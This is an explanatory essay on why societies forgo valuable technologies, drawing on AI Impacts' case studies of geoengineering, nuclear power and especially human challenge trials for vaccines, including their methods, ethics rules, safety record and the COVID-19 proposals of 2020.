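# Why societies sometimes forgo technologies they could build: vaccine challenge trials and other cases

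## What counts as a technology that was forgone

A resisted technological temptation is a case in which somebody could have expected large gains from a technology but did not pursue it, because of harms that would have fallen mainly on other people. The term comes from the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI. The group studies these cases to learn how attitudes towards potentially dangerous AI systems might affect AI development. So far it has studied older technologies: nuclear power, a way of cooling the planet, and a kind of medical trial.

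Human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines are the clearest example of a forgone technology. In a normal Phase 3 trial, researchers give thousands of people either a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see how many in each group catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they avoid this wait by vaccinating a small number of volunteers and then deliberately infecting them under medical care. In April 2020 advocates of this method for COVID-19 vaccines founded 1Day Sooner to represent willing volunteers, and nearly 40,000 people signed up, according to its *Mission, Goals & Principles*. Yet no COVID-19 vaccine went through a challenge trial before approval. A team at Imperial College London ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial, but its goals were to explore how infection develops and to check whether the method was safe, according to CIDRAP's *First COVID-19 human challenge study yields infection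 clues*. Regulators had already approved several vaccines by then, as Jeffrey Heninger notes in his case study of vaccine trials, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Heninger estimates that faster challenge trials could have saved trillions of dollars worldwide, and he attributes the slowness to ethical concerns.

### Three tests

AI Impacts counts a technology as forgone only if the actor had reason to expect a substantial share of its value and held off because of worries about harm that would not directly affect that actor. The worries need not be the actor's own. For example, the definition covers the case of a drug company that believed challenge trials were perfectly safe and gave them up only because an ethics board (a committee that must approve research on people before it starts) would refuse. This gives three tests: whether the technology was feasible, whether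 the actor stood to gain from it, and why the actor held off.

A technology was feasible if somebody could have built or used it with the knowledge of the time. Challenge trials meet this criterion, since researchers had already run them for malaria, influenza, cholera and other diseases. Military weather control is a weaker example, because states that renounced it gave up a weapon that barely worked. A 1977 international convention prohibits it, but the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that cloud seeding in the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable, and that nobody has achieved militarily useful weather control since.

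Opposition can also keep feasibility in doubt. Stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth, would cost perhaps $1–10 billion a year, according to Heninger's study of geoengineering, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Large countries hold off because nobody has done enough research to show that the risks are small. Opponents have prevented that research, so feasibility can be judged only from estimates.

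A case passes the test of gain only if an identifiable actor would have benefited on balance. A benefit to "society" is not enough, because society as a whole does not make the decision. Heninger considers who might gain from geoengineering. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. An oil company would gain little and would risk a backlash in its markets. A large country might have a net gain of about $10 billion a year, which makes large countries the actors most plausibly tempted.

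Motive is the hardest to establish. Most countries condemned and banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, but Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded simply because very few people wanted the technology. A stated concern for the public can also serve a competitor. Sandberg gives the example of margarine, which Canada banned from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. Motives can also be mixed. Matthijs Maas, who surveys abandoned technologies in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to both risk and cost. He also warns of the opposite mistake of assuming in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

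### Four outcomes

A case can pass all three tests and still end in quite different ways.

Some technologies are never used at all. By March 2023, no country had tried stratospheric aerosol injection, and researchers had tried to run two outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither had taken place. Other technologies arrive late or are used less than they could be. Challenge trials are an example, and AI Impacts says explicitly that nobody has fully resisted them. A society can also stop using a technology it already has. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Some countries may also refuse a technology that others embrace. Nuclear power is an example of this too, since France gets about 70% of its electricity from it, according to Heninger's nuclear study, AI Impacts'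 *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

These differences affect what each case can prove. Italy's refusal of nuclear power is good evidence that a single country will bear a large cost for decades while its neighbours go ahead, but it is not evidence that rival countries can hold back together. If a technology endangers everyone wherever it exists, one country's refusal protects nobody. Italian voters could also judge nuclear power by a real accident, whereas opponents of geoengineering by aerosol injection have had to argue from forecasts.

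### Who keeps the value

Value capture is the share of a technology's benefit that its builder can keep. The larger that share, the stronger the temptation to build the technology, and the more we can learn from a refusal.

Suppose a technology would bring society $1 trillion, and its builder could keep $1 billion of this after spending $400 million to build it. The builder would make a profit of $600 million, so it would drop the project if it expected obstacles such as lawsuits, delays or a ruined reputation to cost more than that. Objectors could therefore stop the project by threatening the builder with little more than $600 million in costs, though the size of society's loss may make them look immensely powerful. If the builder could keep a tenth of the benefit instead of a thousandth, its profit would be $99.6 billion, and the same lawsuits would hardly affect its decision.

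Let *B* be the benefit to society, *s* the share the builder keeps, *C* the cost of building and *R* the cost that resistance imposes. A builder who cares only about money goes ahead when *sB* − *C* is greater than *R*. If such a builder abandons a project, we can infer that *R* was at least *sB* − *C*, but we can infer very little about *R* from *B* alone.

Innovators normally capture a small share of the value they create. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises work by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations after the Second World War. On a trillion dollars of surplus, that would be $22 billion. The figure is an average over very different industries, and Nordhaus expected firms with strong patents, such as drug makers, to keep more.

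COVID-19 vaccines are a counterexample. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) valued the world's capacity to make 3 billion courses a year at $17.4 trillion, or more than $5,800 per course. Producers received $6 to $40 per course, at most 0.7% of the benefit, and their profit was lower than that. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the first courses do the most good. For an additional billion courses a year, the benefit falls to between $576 and $989 per course, but the same prices are still only 0.6% to 7% of it.

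Researchers at AI Impacts disagree somewhat about what this implies for challenge trials. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars in extra profit by releasing a vaccine two months earlier. His colleague Rick Korzekwa is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023, later retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*), Korzekwa cannot tell whether the temptation across the three case studies was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion, and he calls this the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance. This doubt matters less when governments decide. Health ministries exist to produce benefits that companies cannot charge for, and Korzekwa notes that governments do spend money on such benefits. For a government in 2020,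 the value of an earlier vaccine was much closer to the full sum.

### The technology completion conjecture

Many people think such refusals make no difference in the end, because somebody will build whatever can be built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a more careful version of this idea in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that researchers may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or that general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

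Bostrom did not present the conjecture as certain. It would be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people worked on it, or if people could have developed an important technology but never did, even though research in general continued. A technology forgone for good would be a counterexample of the second kind if there were no other way to get the same capability.

No recorded case can yet count as a forgone technology under Bostrom's conjecture, which, as Sandberg stresses, concerns the whole span of history. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and it took engineers until 1991 to build most of it. A refusal of thirty or fifty years is short by comparison. A technology that arrives late, or that one country gives up, does not count against the conjecture either, because humanity still has the capability. Only a technology that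 nobody ever developed would refute it, and one would have to wait indefinitely to be sure.

The conjecture also rules out much less than people sometimes suppose. It is consistent with a society putting off a technology for a century, or learning how to make it and then not making it. Bostrom allows that research funding choices can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and he adds that having a capability does not mean anyone will use it.

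Delay can be valuable in itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models an agent who learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because the agent cannot undo it, and waiting has a downside because the agent wants the benefits soon. Restraint today is therefore valuable in the way a financial option is, because the agent can still stop if it learns in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous to develop further. Sandberg is more pessimistic about how long restraint can last. He finds that none of the historical bans was completely effective, and he expects that somebody will eventually develop any deadly technology that needs only small, cheap facilities.

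### Where the cases come from

The AI Impacts project grew out of an argument about inevitability. In December 2022 the group's Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, objected to the common view that trying to slow a technology is futile and extreme. She replied with a list of technologies that she guessed to be valuable, and whose research or uptake seemed to her far slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics:

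- medical research, including vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that by her figures kills 500,000 people a year, and on which she says the US Food and Drug Administration banned human vaccine trials from the 1970s to the 2000s
- nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering
- genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and early gene splicing
- human cloning and the genetic modification of humans
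- nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons
- recreational drugs
- much research on human beings, and fields that scientists find embarrassing

Grace said her list was guesswork and incomplete, and she wondered whether the weapons were useful enough to belong on it. She also used the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. The delay supports her broader point that economic forces are weaker than people assume, but it fails the test of motive because nobody was holding penicillin back out of concern for others.

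Heninger's three case studies followed in March 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* sets out their results roughly as follows.

| Technology | Key actors | Estimated value forgone | Period, up to the present | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organisations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | From 1974 (first proposal) or 2006 (end of a scientific taboo) | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
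| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | From 1964 (cancellation of a Californian plant), 1987 (Italian referendum) or 2011 (German decision to close plants) | Political decisions; local opposition that grew into national movements; accidents that swayed opinion |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone | From 1974 (US law creating ethics boards) | Ethics boards get more blame for harm than credit for benefit |

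The sums in the table are rough. Heninger's nuclear study estimates the loss to the United States alone at tens of billions of dollars a year, which is already above the range shown. More importantly, the trillions for geoengineering and vaccines are gains to the whole world, and the actors listed beside them would have received only part of those gains. A large country might gain $10 billion a year from geoengineering, which is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the figure shown. In the vaccine case, ethics boards would have gained almost nothing, so they were resisting a temptation that another party felt.

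The collection also doesn't show how often restraint happens. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picks a promising one to study. That is a sensible way to find out whether such cases exist, but it leaves out the many technologies that people worried about and built anyway.

As of October 2023, AI Impacts had not investigated most of the candidates on its list. It called these eleven plausible: chlorofluorocarbons, nanotechnology, airships, the genetic engineering of humans, studies that ethics or privacy rules prevented, recreational drugs, dietary restrictions, genetically modified crops, nuclear explosions for construction work, fracking, and various weapons. Some of these may turn out not to qualify. To count airships, for instance, one would first have to show that aeroplanes did not simply do the job better.

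## Human challenge trials: method, rules and safety record

How much the world lost by using challenge trials sparingly depends on what they can do that ordinary trials cannot and on how dangerous they are for volunteers.

### Why Phase 3 trials are slow

A Phase 3 vaccine trial measures efficacy, the proportion by which the vaccine cuts the risk of disease. Researchers randomly assign people to receive the vaccine or a placebo, so that the two groups face the same risk. If 2% of the placebo group and 0.5% of the vaccine group fall ill, the vaccine has prevented three quarters of the expected cases, so its efficacy is 75%.

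Researchers spend most of a field trial waiting for participants to catch the disease. They can learn about efficacy only from people who are exposed to it, and they cannot control how many will be. Field trials of vaccines therefore involve more than 10,000 people and last for months or years, depending on local transmission, according to WHO's *Key Criteria for the ethical acceptability of Covid-19 human challenge studies*. Pfizer's COVID-19 trial took only about four months in 2020, which AI Impacts attributes to an unusually common disease and an unusually effective vaccine.

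Field trials sometimes see no cases of the disease they are studying. *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development* (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) reviews vaccine challenge trials for 19 pathogens (disease-causing organisms), including Shigella, a bacterium that causes dysentery. In a field trial of a Shigella vaccine, researchers followed 1,398 military recruits for up to seven months and saw no cases, so they could not estimate its efficacy. A challenge trial with 51 volunteers did produce an estimate. Of the 30 vaccinated people, 9 fell ill, compared with 10 of the other 21, a disappointing efficacy of about 36%.

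### Why a hundred volunteers can be enough

A six-month field trial of a vaccine with 60% efficacy might have 50 people in each group. If one person in 500 catches the disease over that time, researchers would expect a tenth of a case in the placebo group, so they would probably see no cases. If they instead deliberately exposed all 100 volunteers, 70% of the unvaccinated ones could realistically become infected. *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* (Adams-Phipps, Toomey and colleagues, 2022) found that between 68% and 70% of the people exposed in such trials since 1980 caught the infection. The table shows how large a field trial would have to be to produce the same number of cases.

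| | Challenge trial | Field trial |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of infection without the vaccine | 70% | 0.2% |
| People in each group | 50 | 17,500 |
| Expected cases, placebo group | 35 | 35 |
| Expected cases, vaccine group | 14 | 14 |

A gap of 35 cases to 14 is very unlikely to be due to chance in either trial, but the field trial needs 35,000 people to get that many cases. If the attack rate (the share of unvaccinated people who catch the disease) is *a*, researchers need *k*/*a* people in the placebo group to expect *k* cases there. Raising *a* from 0.2% to 70% makes the trial 350 times smaller. Researchers in the field can also follow half as many people for twice as long, if the disease keeps spreading at the same rate.

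Challenge trials are smaller in practice too, with an average of 55 volunteers, compared with 1,262 for all trials of treatments and vaccines on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry (Toomey, Adams-Phipps and colleagues, 2025, *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*). They also produce results quickly. The San Francisco company Vaxart gave its experimental norovirus vaccine to about half of a group of more than 100 volunteers, and a month later had all of them drink the virus. Researchers took just over a week to see how well the vaccine worked (*How deliberately giving people illnesses is supercharging medicine*).

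A hundred volunteers, however, are too few to show that a vaccine is safe. If a side effect affects one vaccinated person in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is half a percent among 50 people and about 83% among 17,500. Some harms also affect only certain groups. In 1967 researchers tested a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which infects the lungs, and many of the vaccinated infants became sicker than usual when they later caught the virus naturally. Two died, according to Scientific American's *How Human Challenge Trials Can Accelerate Vaccine Development*. A challenge trial in healthy adults might well have missed this. AI Impacts therefore assumes a separate, larger safety trial alongside challenge trials when it estimates how much time they could save by replacing Phase 3 trials.

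### How researchers run a challenge trial

Researchers begin by writing a protocol and getting an ethics board to approve it. They also have to produce the challenge agent, the strain of virus, bacterium or parasite they will give to volunteers. The strain should resemble what people catch in ordinary life, or the result may not apply outside the trial.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the challenge agent like an experimental drug. Manufacturers must follow Good Manufacturing Practice, which requires dedicated facilities, specially trained staff and repeated checks. They must also test the agent for contamination, which can take up to a month with older methods. Genetic sequencing could do this in days, but the FDA has not made clear when it would accept the results, according to *Unblocking Human Challenge Trials for Faster Progress* (2024) by Fraser-Urquhart and Morrison,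 who both work for the volunteers' group 1Day Sooner. They argue that the standards suit drugs made in large, repeated batches, whereas a challenge agent is usually made once, in a small batch. Most challenge trials take place in Europe and Britain, where regulators do not require the same standards for the agent.

Researchers next find the right dose by giving a few volunteers a very small amount of the pathogen, then giving others progressively more, until people develop mild but not severe symptoms. If the dose is too low, too few people in the placebo group fall ill to show whether the vaccine works. If it is too high, it can overwhelm protection that would be sufficient against ordinary exposure. Some pathogens cause illness much more reliably than others. *Symptoms and adverse events in controlled human infection models* (Götz, Luga and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly everyone exposed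 to malaria developed it, but only about half of those exposed to typhoid and paratyphoid did.

All this preparation typically takes at least 12 to 18 months, although AI Impacts cites an estimate that it could take as little as eight months. The trial itself can take two months. Most of the delay therefore comes from preparation, which researchers do not have to repeat in full when they test another vaccine against the same strain. Abo and colleagues propose keeping a bank of well-studied agents and centres that are ready to use them.

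For the main trial, staff screen volunteers for heart problems, pregnancy and other conditions that would raise the risk. They may also test whether volunteers have understood the plan. Each volunteer receives the vaccine or a placebo, and after allowing time for immunity to develop, staff expose everyone to the agent in a way that depends on the disease. Volunteers in norovirus trials drink the virus. DT Next's *Would You Get Sick in the Name of Science?* describes a malaria trial in Baltimore in which a volunteer let infected mosquitoes bite his arm. Staff had asked him not to shower the night before so that his smell would attract the mosquitoes more. That trial tested an antibody drug, but the method works for the same reasons as in a vaccine trial.

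If the infection could spread, volunteers stay in isolation until the risk has passed. Researchers running trials of some gut infections also turn away people who handle food for a living. Doctors watch for symptoms and give treatment where it exists. At the end, researchers compare how many people in each group caught the infection, how ill they became and how much of the pathogen they shed.

Because staff know exactly when each person was exposed to the pathogen, they can also take blood samples before and after exposure to look for a correlate of protection, a measurable immune response that predicts who will be protected. In cholera trials, people whose levels of a certain antibody had risen at least fourfold resisted later infection. Researchers can then test blood for such a marker to judge a vaccine in a new group without infecting anyone.

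### How the rules arose

Researchers deliberately infected people long before there were rules about it. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner gave cowpox to James Phipps, an eight-year-old boy, and then exposed him to smallpox to show he was now immune. In the following century, some doctors experimented on themselves or their colleagues, and others on children, prisoners or hospital patients. Deaths often caused an outcry. In 1898 the physician William Osler called it criminal to inject someone with a dangerous poison without their permission.

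Two years later, Walter Reed, who was studying yellow fever in Cuba for the US Army, introduced written consent by asking volunteers to sign a form that set out the risks. His research established that mosquitoes carry the disease. AI Impacts counts four deaths in the Cuban experiments, including one of the doctors. Despite the volunteers' consent, it says, public anger in the United States ended the experiments.

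During the Second World War, German and Japanese researchers infected prisoners in the worst abuses in the history of the method. The Nuremberg Code followed in 1947. It was the first set of international rules for medical research on people, and it begins by requiring the subject's voluntary consent. But the Code did not stop unethical research in the West. From 1954 to 1971, researchers at the Willowbrook School in New York infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials observed Black men with syphilis for decades and left them untreated. Tuskegee was not a challenge trial, since the men already had the disease, but it did as much as Willowbrook to discredit research on people who could not protect themselves. Prisoners were also still taking part in challenge trials, and Abo and colleagues include a Shigella vaccine trial, published in 1972,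 that involved 118 of them.

Willowbrook and Tuskegee were warning shots, meaning accidents or scandals that shape a technology's rules and that its later opponents keep citing. These and other cases led Congress to pass the National Research Act of 1974, which established institutional review boards, the American form of ethics board. Some institutions had already been reviewing research for decades, and others resisted the boards for decades afterwards.

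Challenge trials became less common in the second half of the century. *Harnessing controlled human infection models to accelerate vaccine development*, a review of their possible use against tropical diseases, attributes this to ethical concerns and past abuses, but also to the rise of animal models, which gave researchers another way to test vaccines. Part of the decline therefore came from researchers switching methods, which would not count as resistance.

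### What an ethics board has to weigh

An ethics board reviewing a challenge trial must weigh the risk to healthy volunteers, who will get little or no medical benefit, against the value of the knowledge to everyone else. It must also consider whether volunteers' consent is well informed and whether they might infect others. WHO's *Human challenge trials for vaccine development* acknowledges that such research can seem to conflict with the medical principle of doing no harm. Abo and colleagues reply that ordinary medicine already accepts something similar in the first trials of most new drugs, where healthy volunteers take a partly unknown risk for no direct benefit.

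Boards have no agreed limit on risk, so a great deal depends on how cautious a particular board is. Götz and colleagues, most of whom work at the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany's vaccine regulator, found no accepted definition of which risks are acceptable, and they think this can lead to inconsistent decisions. They also point out that the infection has to be mild enough to protect volunteers but close enough to the real disease to predict how a vaccine will perform in the real world.

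Boards normally allow trials of diseases that doctors can cure, such as malaria, typhoid and cholera, or that clear up on their own, such as colds and norovirus. A volunteer who gains nothing medically can reasonably agree to a week of fever, but lasting damage or death would be much harder to justify. Malaria, influenza and rhinovirus (the usual cause of colds) account for more than half of the studies that Adams-Phipps and colleagues counted, and nearly two thirds of the people exposed.

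Researchers can sometimes get around the limit by using a milder substitute. To study tuberculosis, they have infected volunteers with BCG, the weakened bacterium in the standard vaccine. To test a newer smallpox vaccine, they gave it to volunteers, followed it with an older live-virus vaccine, and checked whether the older vaccine caused a smaller skin reaction. *Attenuated viral strains of priority pathogens for potential use* looks for weakened forms of Ebola, Lassa, Nipah and other dangerous viruses that might serve the same purpose. Only nine of the 13,078 results from its search were suitable studies. Even a trial with a safe substitute would not show how well a vaccine protects against the severe disease.

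### The safety record

Advocates usually cite figures from Adams-Phipps and colleagues, who searched for challenge trials published between 1980 and 2021. They found 308 studies in which researchers had exposed 15,046 people to a pathogen. Nobody died, and 24 people had a serious adverse event, such as one that put them in hospital.

The 24 serious events were reported among about 10,000 people, a rate of roughly 0.2%, or one in 400. The full total of 15,046 is too large a denominator because about a third of the papers contain no data on serious events, and one research team had lost its volunteers' records in a flooded storage facility. Fraser-Urquhart and Morrison incorrectly write that data were available for more than 15,000.

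Most of the events were brief. Several people needed treatment for severe vomiting or diarrhoea, and three developed hepatitis that their doctors blamed on an experimental malaria drug. The most worrying cases involved the heart. Two people had confirmed or probable inflammation of the heart muscle, one after RSV and the other after malaria. A 21-year-old man developed an enlarged, weakened heart, possibly because of the influenza virus he had received. He recovered with treatment, but five years later his heart still pumped at the low end of the normal range. Adams-Phipps and colleagues count no cases of permanent damage.

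Ordinary illness was common. In trials where researchers graded symptoms, between 6% and 16% of volunteers had at least one severe symptom. The range is wide because many papers list symptoms but not how many people had them.

The safety record appears good but is incomplete. 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for challenge trials, funded much of the work and employed several of the authors, although others came from universities and the full dataset is public. The search also missed trials that appeared only as case reports, including one about a heart complication after experimental malaria. Toomey and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, compared 46 registry entries with the published papers and found five serious events that the papers had left out. Researchers had posted results for only a quarter of the completed trials in the registry, so checking it can't reveal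 every omission.

Few teams follow volunteers for long enough to detect delayed harm. An infection can persist after treatment even when doctors consider the disease treatable. Götz and colleagues cite a trial of schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, in which repeated treatment failed to cure 4 of 13 volunteers. Three of the four had cleared the infection on their own by the one-year check.

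If nobody dies among *n* people, we can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below about 3/*n*, which for 15,046 people is one in 5,000. The true risk is probably much lower for a cold. But the record comes almost entirely from diseases that boards had approved because they were mild or treatable, so it is of little use for estimating how dangerous it would be to infect people with a new virus.

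### What the trials have contributed to vaccines

Abo and colleagues examined more than 80 vaccine challenge trials covering 19 pathogens. Vaccines against seven of those pathogens had also gone through Phase 3 or later studies, so researchers can check how well the small challenge trials predicted the results of the larger studies.

The clearest success is Vaxchora, a cholera vaccine for travellers. In a trial of 101 American volunteers, designed with the FDA's advice, its efficacy was 90% ten days after vaccination and 80% after three months. The FDA approved it in 2016, the first time it had approved a vaccine based on a challenge trial. Cholera was unusually well suited to this approach. The disease was too rare in the United States for a Phase 3 trial there, strains of the bacterium differ little, and the volunteers resembled the travellers who would use the vaccine because neither group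 had been exposed to cholera before.

For other vaccines the match was less reliable.

| Vaccine | Efficacy in challenge trials | Efficacy in field trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera, killed, oral | 64% | 58–75% |
| Typhoid, killed, oral | 7% | 0–25% |
| Typhoid, live, oral | 87% | 50% |
| Typhoid conjugate | 55% or 87%, depending on how researchers defined illness | 79–85% |
| Malaria (RTS,S) | 13–86%, depending on dose and schedule | 26–55% |
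| RSV | 87% | 86% in older adults (interim result) |
| Influenza, live, nasal | 85% | 10% |
| Influenza, experimental T-cell vaccine | 60%, then 2% in a later trial | None |

Challenge trials can overestimate how well a vaccine will work in the field, as happened with the nasal influenza vaccine. Researchers had chosen 60 volunteers with few antibodies to the strains used, whereas the adults in the field trial had been exposed to influenza many times and already had some immunity. The two trials also defined illness differently. The vaccine worked well in young children, who have had less influenza. The T-cell vaccine's first challenge trial was misleading for a simpler reason. It had only 22 participants, too few to be reliable, and the field trial that followed, with nearly 3,000, was disappointing. Challenge trials can also underestimate a vaccine. An old Shigella vaccine was 48% effective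 in a challenge trial with a strict definition of illness, and later did far better among soldiers and children.

The trials have also helped researchers improve vaccines and drop bad ones. Researchers used them to choose doses, schedules and added ingredients for the malaria vaccine RTS,S, which WHO recommended in 2021. Challenge volunteers also contributed to a second malaria vaccine, R21, which health workers have begun giving to babies in Ivory Coast and South Sudan, according to The Financial Gazette's *Why some people are volunteering to be infected with diseases*. A challenge trial of 49 adults found that a tuberculosis booster gave no added benefit, but researchers had already begun field trials in thousands of children and adults. Abo and colleagues suggest that the field trials might never have gone ahead if the challenge trial had come first.

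They nevertheless conclude that challenge trials will only rarely make Phase 3 trials unnecessary. If so, running too few challenge trials usually means that researchers choose more slowly among candidate vaccines and waste money on weak ones. That is a real loss, but a smaller one than the Vaxchora case suggests.

### How common they are now

The number of challenge trials has risen since ethics boards became standard, though not steadily. Adams-Phipps and colleagues found 31 studies from the 1980s, 68 from the 1990s, 57 from the 2000s and 106 from the 2010s. They could not tell whether challenge trials had grown faster than clinical trials in general. By April 2023, the American registry listed 344 challenge trials.

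Interest has grown further since the pandemic. A New York Times report quoted in *Challenge trials are becoming more accepted* (2025) said funding had "poured in", and *Human challenge trials have never been more popular* (2025) reports that more people were volunteering by the end of that year than ever before. Companies have also become keener. Citeline's *World’s Largest Commercial Human Challenge Trials Unit Launched* describes a British firm that expanded because drug developers were including such trials in their plans without needing to be persuaded.

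Challenge trials continued in 2026. Researchers in Montreal and Halifax began Canada's first influenza challenge study (Chin 2026, *A Canadian first*). In August a consortium led by Imperial College London was recruiting for its second coronavirus study, according to its website, MUSICC. In October a team including researchers at the US National Institutes of Health published a dengue challenge trial with 45 adults (summarised in Frontier 2026, *Dengue virus controlled human challenge reveals that preexisting immunity shapes viral replication*).

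The range of diseases has widened too. Since 2010 researchers have run the first challenge trials of whooping cough, schistosomiasis and pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia. COVID-19 followed in 2021, and volunteers now take part in gonorrhoea trials as well. Researchers are also working on pneumococcus in Malawi and schistosomiasis in Uganda, where the diseases are common. This should make results more relevant to the people who most need the vaccines, but some countries, such as Vietnam, have no rules specific to challenge trials. *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics* (Kestelyn, 2026) found that medical and public health students in Vietnam cautiously supported challenge trials, but less than they supported ordinary clinical trials.

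Even so, challenge trials remain a small part of medical research. Only about 30 begin each year, or 2% of all trials in infectious disease, according to an expert quoted by PharmaVoice. Societies have restricted and slowed the method without refusing it, but it is harder to say how much of this is due to ethical objections. Toomey and colleagues also mention doubts about whether the results apply to other people, and a lack of steady investment. In the United States, strict manufacturing rules raise the cost, and companies cannot be sure that the FDA will give the results much weight. Any of these reasons might lead a firm to avoid a challenge trial, even if its ethics board would have approved it.

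## COVID-19 challenge trials, 2020 to 2022: what was proposed and what was run

COVID-19 fell outside the limits that ethics boards normally set for challenge trials, because it could kill and doctors had no proven treatment in early 2020. Even so, some researchers were already considering a challenge trial in February and March, including Matthew Memoli of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Meta Roestenberg of Leiden University and Garth Rapeport of Imperial College London. All three had been running challenge trials for more than a decade, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022), a history of the decisions that followed. Their institutions all went on to prepare for a COVID-19 trial, but only Imperial ran one during the pandemic.

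### The proposal of March 2020

The first academic article on COVID-19 challenge trials, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020), appeared as a preprint on 24 March 2020 and in a journal a week later. In it, a philosopher and two epidemiologists proposed replacing the Phase 3 trial of a COVID-19 vaccine with a challenge trial and a separate safety study.

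The volunteers would be healthy people aged 20 to 45 who had never had the virus and who lived where it was spreading quickly. Younger people were at even lower risk, but the minimum age was meant to ensure that volunteers could give mature consent. The trial would add less risk for people from badly affected areas, because many of them would probably have caught the virus anyway.

Researchers would first isolate some volunteers for up to two weeks to make sure they were not already infected. They would then use the usual methods to find a dose that infected most people without making them sicker than others of the same age who caught the virus naturally. Eyal and his co-authors thought this dose-finding might take several weeks and could begin before any vaccine was ready to test.

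About 100 more volunteers would then take part in the vaccine trial itself. Since many young people would have few symptoms, researchers might measure the amount of virus in each person's throat every day and compare the totals between the two groups. They could also compare how soon symptoms began or how many people became infected. Anyone who fell ill would have priority for scarce hospital care.

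The proposal also addressed a danger specific to coronaviruses. Some experimental vaccines against the related diseases SARS and MERS had made later infections worse in animals. Researchers would therefore infect volunteers in small groups, one after another, and stop at the first strong sign that a vaccine was making infections worse.

If the vaccine worked, researchers would give it to at least 3,000 people in the general population, compare them with a placebo group and look for side effects. They would not deliberately infect anyone in this study. It would include elderly and chronically ill people, who were most likely to need the vaccine but too vulnerable for the challenge trial. Researchers could compare their immune responses with those of the young volunteers to estimate whether the vaccine would protect them too. The company could apply for a licence after several months, while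 researchers continued to follow the participants.

Three thousand people is a small number for detecting rare side effects. A side effect that strikes one vaccinated person in 10,000 would have about a 26% chance of appearing even once among them. Eyal and colleagues relied on monitoring after approval to find rarer harms and to check that the vaccine worked as well against natural infection as it had in the trial. They did not ask anyone to pause ordinary trials in the meantime.

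They expected their method to save several months, but that depended on how quickly researchers could prepare. The vaccine scientist Stanley Plotkin and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who also proposed challenge trials that spring, thought preparation might take only a few months. A group of experts advising an NIH partnership with industry estimated a year or more if researchers worked at their normal pace. Rosenheck thinks it would have been more realistic to use challenge trials to choose the best of the dozens of vaccines in development for Phase 3. The most widely supported proposal was narrower still, to use challenge trials if the virus stopped spreading before the vaccines were ready. Field testing would then be impossible, and a challenge trial might be the only way to get an answer. Even some otherwise sceptical people accepted this.

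### The volunteers and the WHO criteria

People began volunteering while academics were still debating the proposal, and about 38,000 from 166 countries signed up with 1Day Sooner. Signing up did not commit them to a trial, and many would have been ineligible. But the first British study needed only 36 people, so a lack of volunteers did not hold the trials back.

The group also campaigned. *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*, a review of vaccine research, describes an open letter to the British health authorities dated 14 October 2020. More than 100 scientists and other professionals signed it, including 15 Nobel laureates. The British government announced funding for challenge trials six days later. The review says the letter prompted the British work, but it cannot have, because preparations had been under way since May.

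That month the World Health Organization (WHO) published its eight criteria for an acceptable COVID-19 challenge trial:

- The trial must have a strong scientific justification.
- Its potential benefits must outweigh its risks.
- Researchers must consult the public as well as experts and policymakers.
- Researchers, funders, regulators and governments must coordinate their work.
- The trial must take place where staff can meet the highest scientific, clinical and ethical standards.
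- Researchers must choose volunteers so as to keep the risks low, which at first meant healthy people aged about 18 to 30.
- A specialised independent committee must review the plans.
- Volunteers must give rigorous informed consent.

WHO thus accepted that such a trial could be ethical, but did not recommend running one. It also asked an advisory group to consider how to set up a closely monitored trial in healthy volunteers. The group, which included Plotkin, published *Viewpoint of a WHO Advisory Group* in August (Levine, Abdullah and colleagues, 2020).

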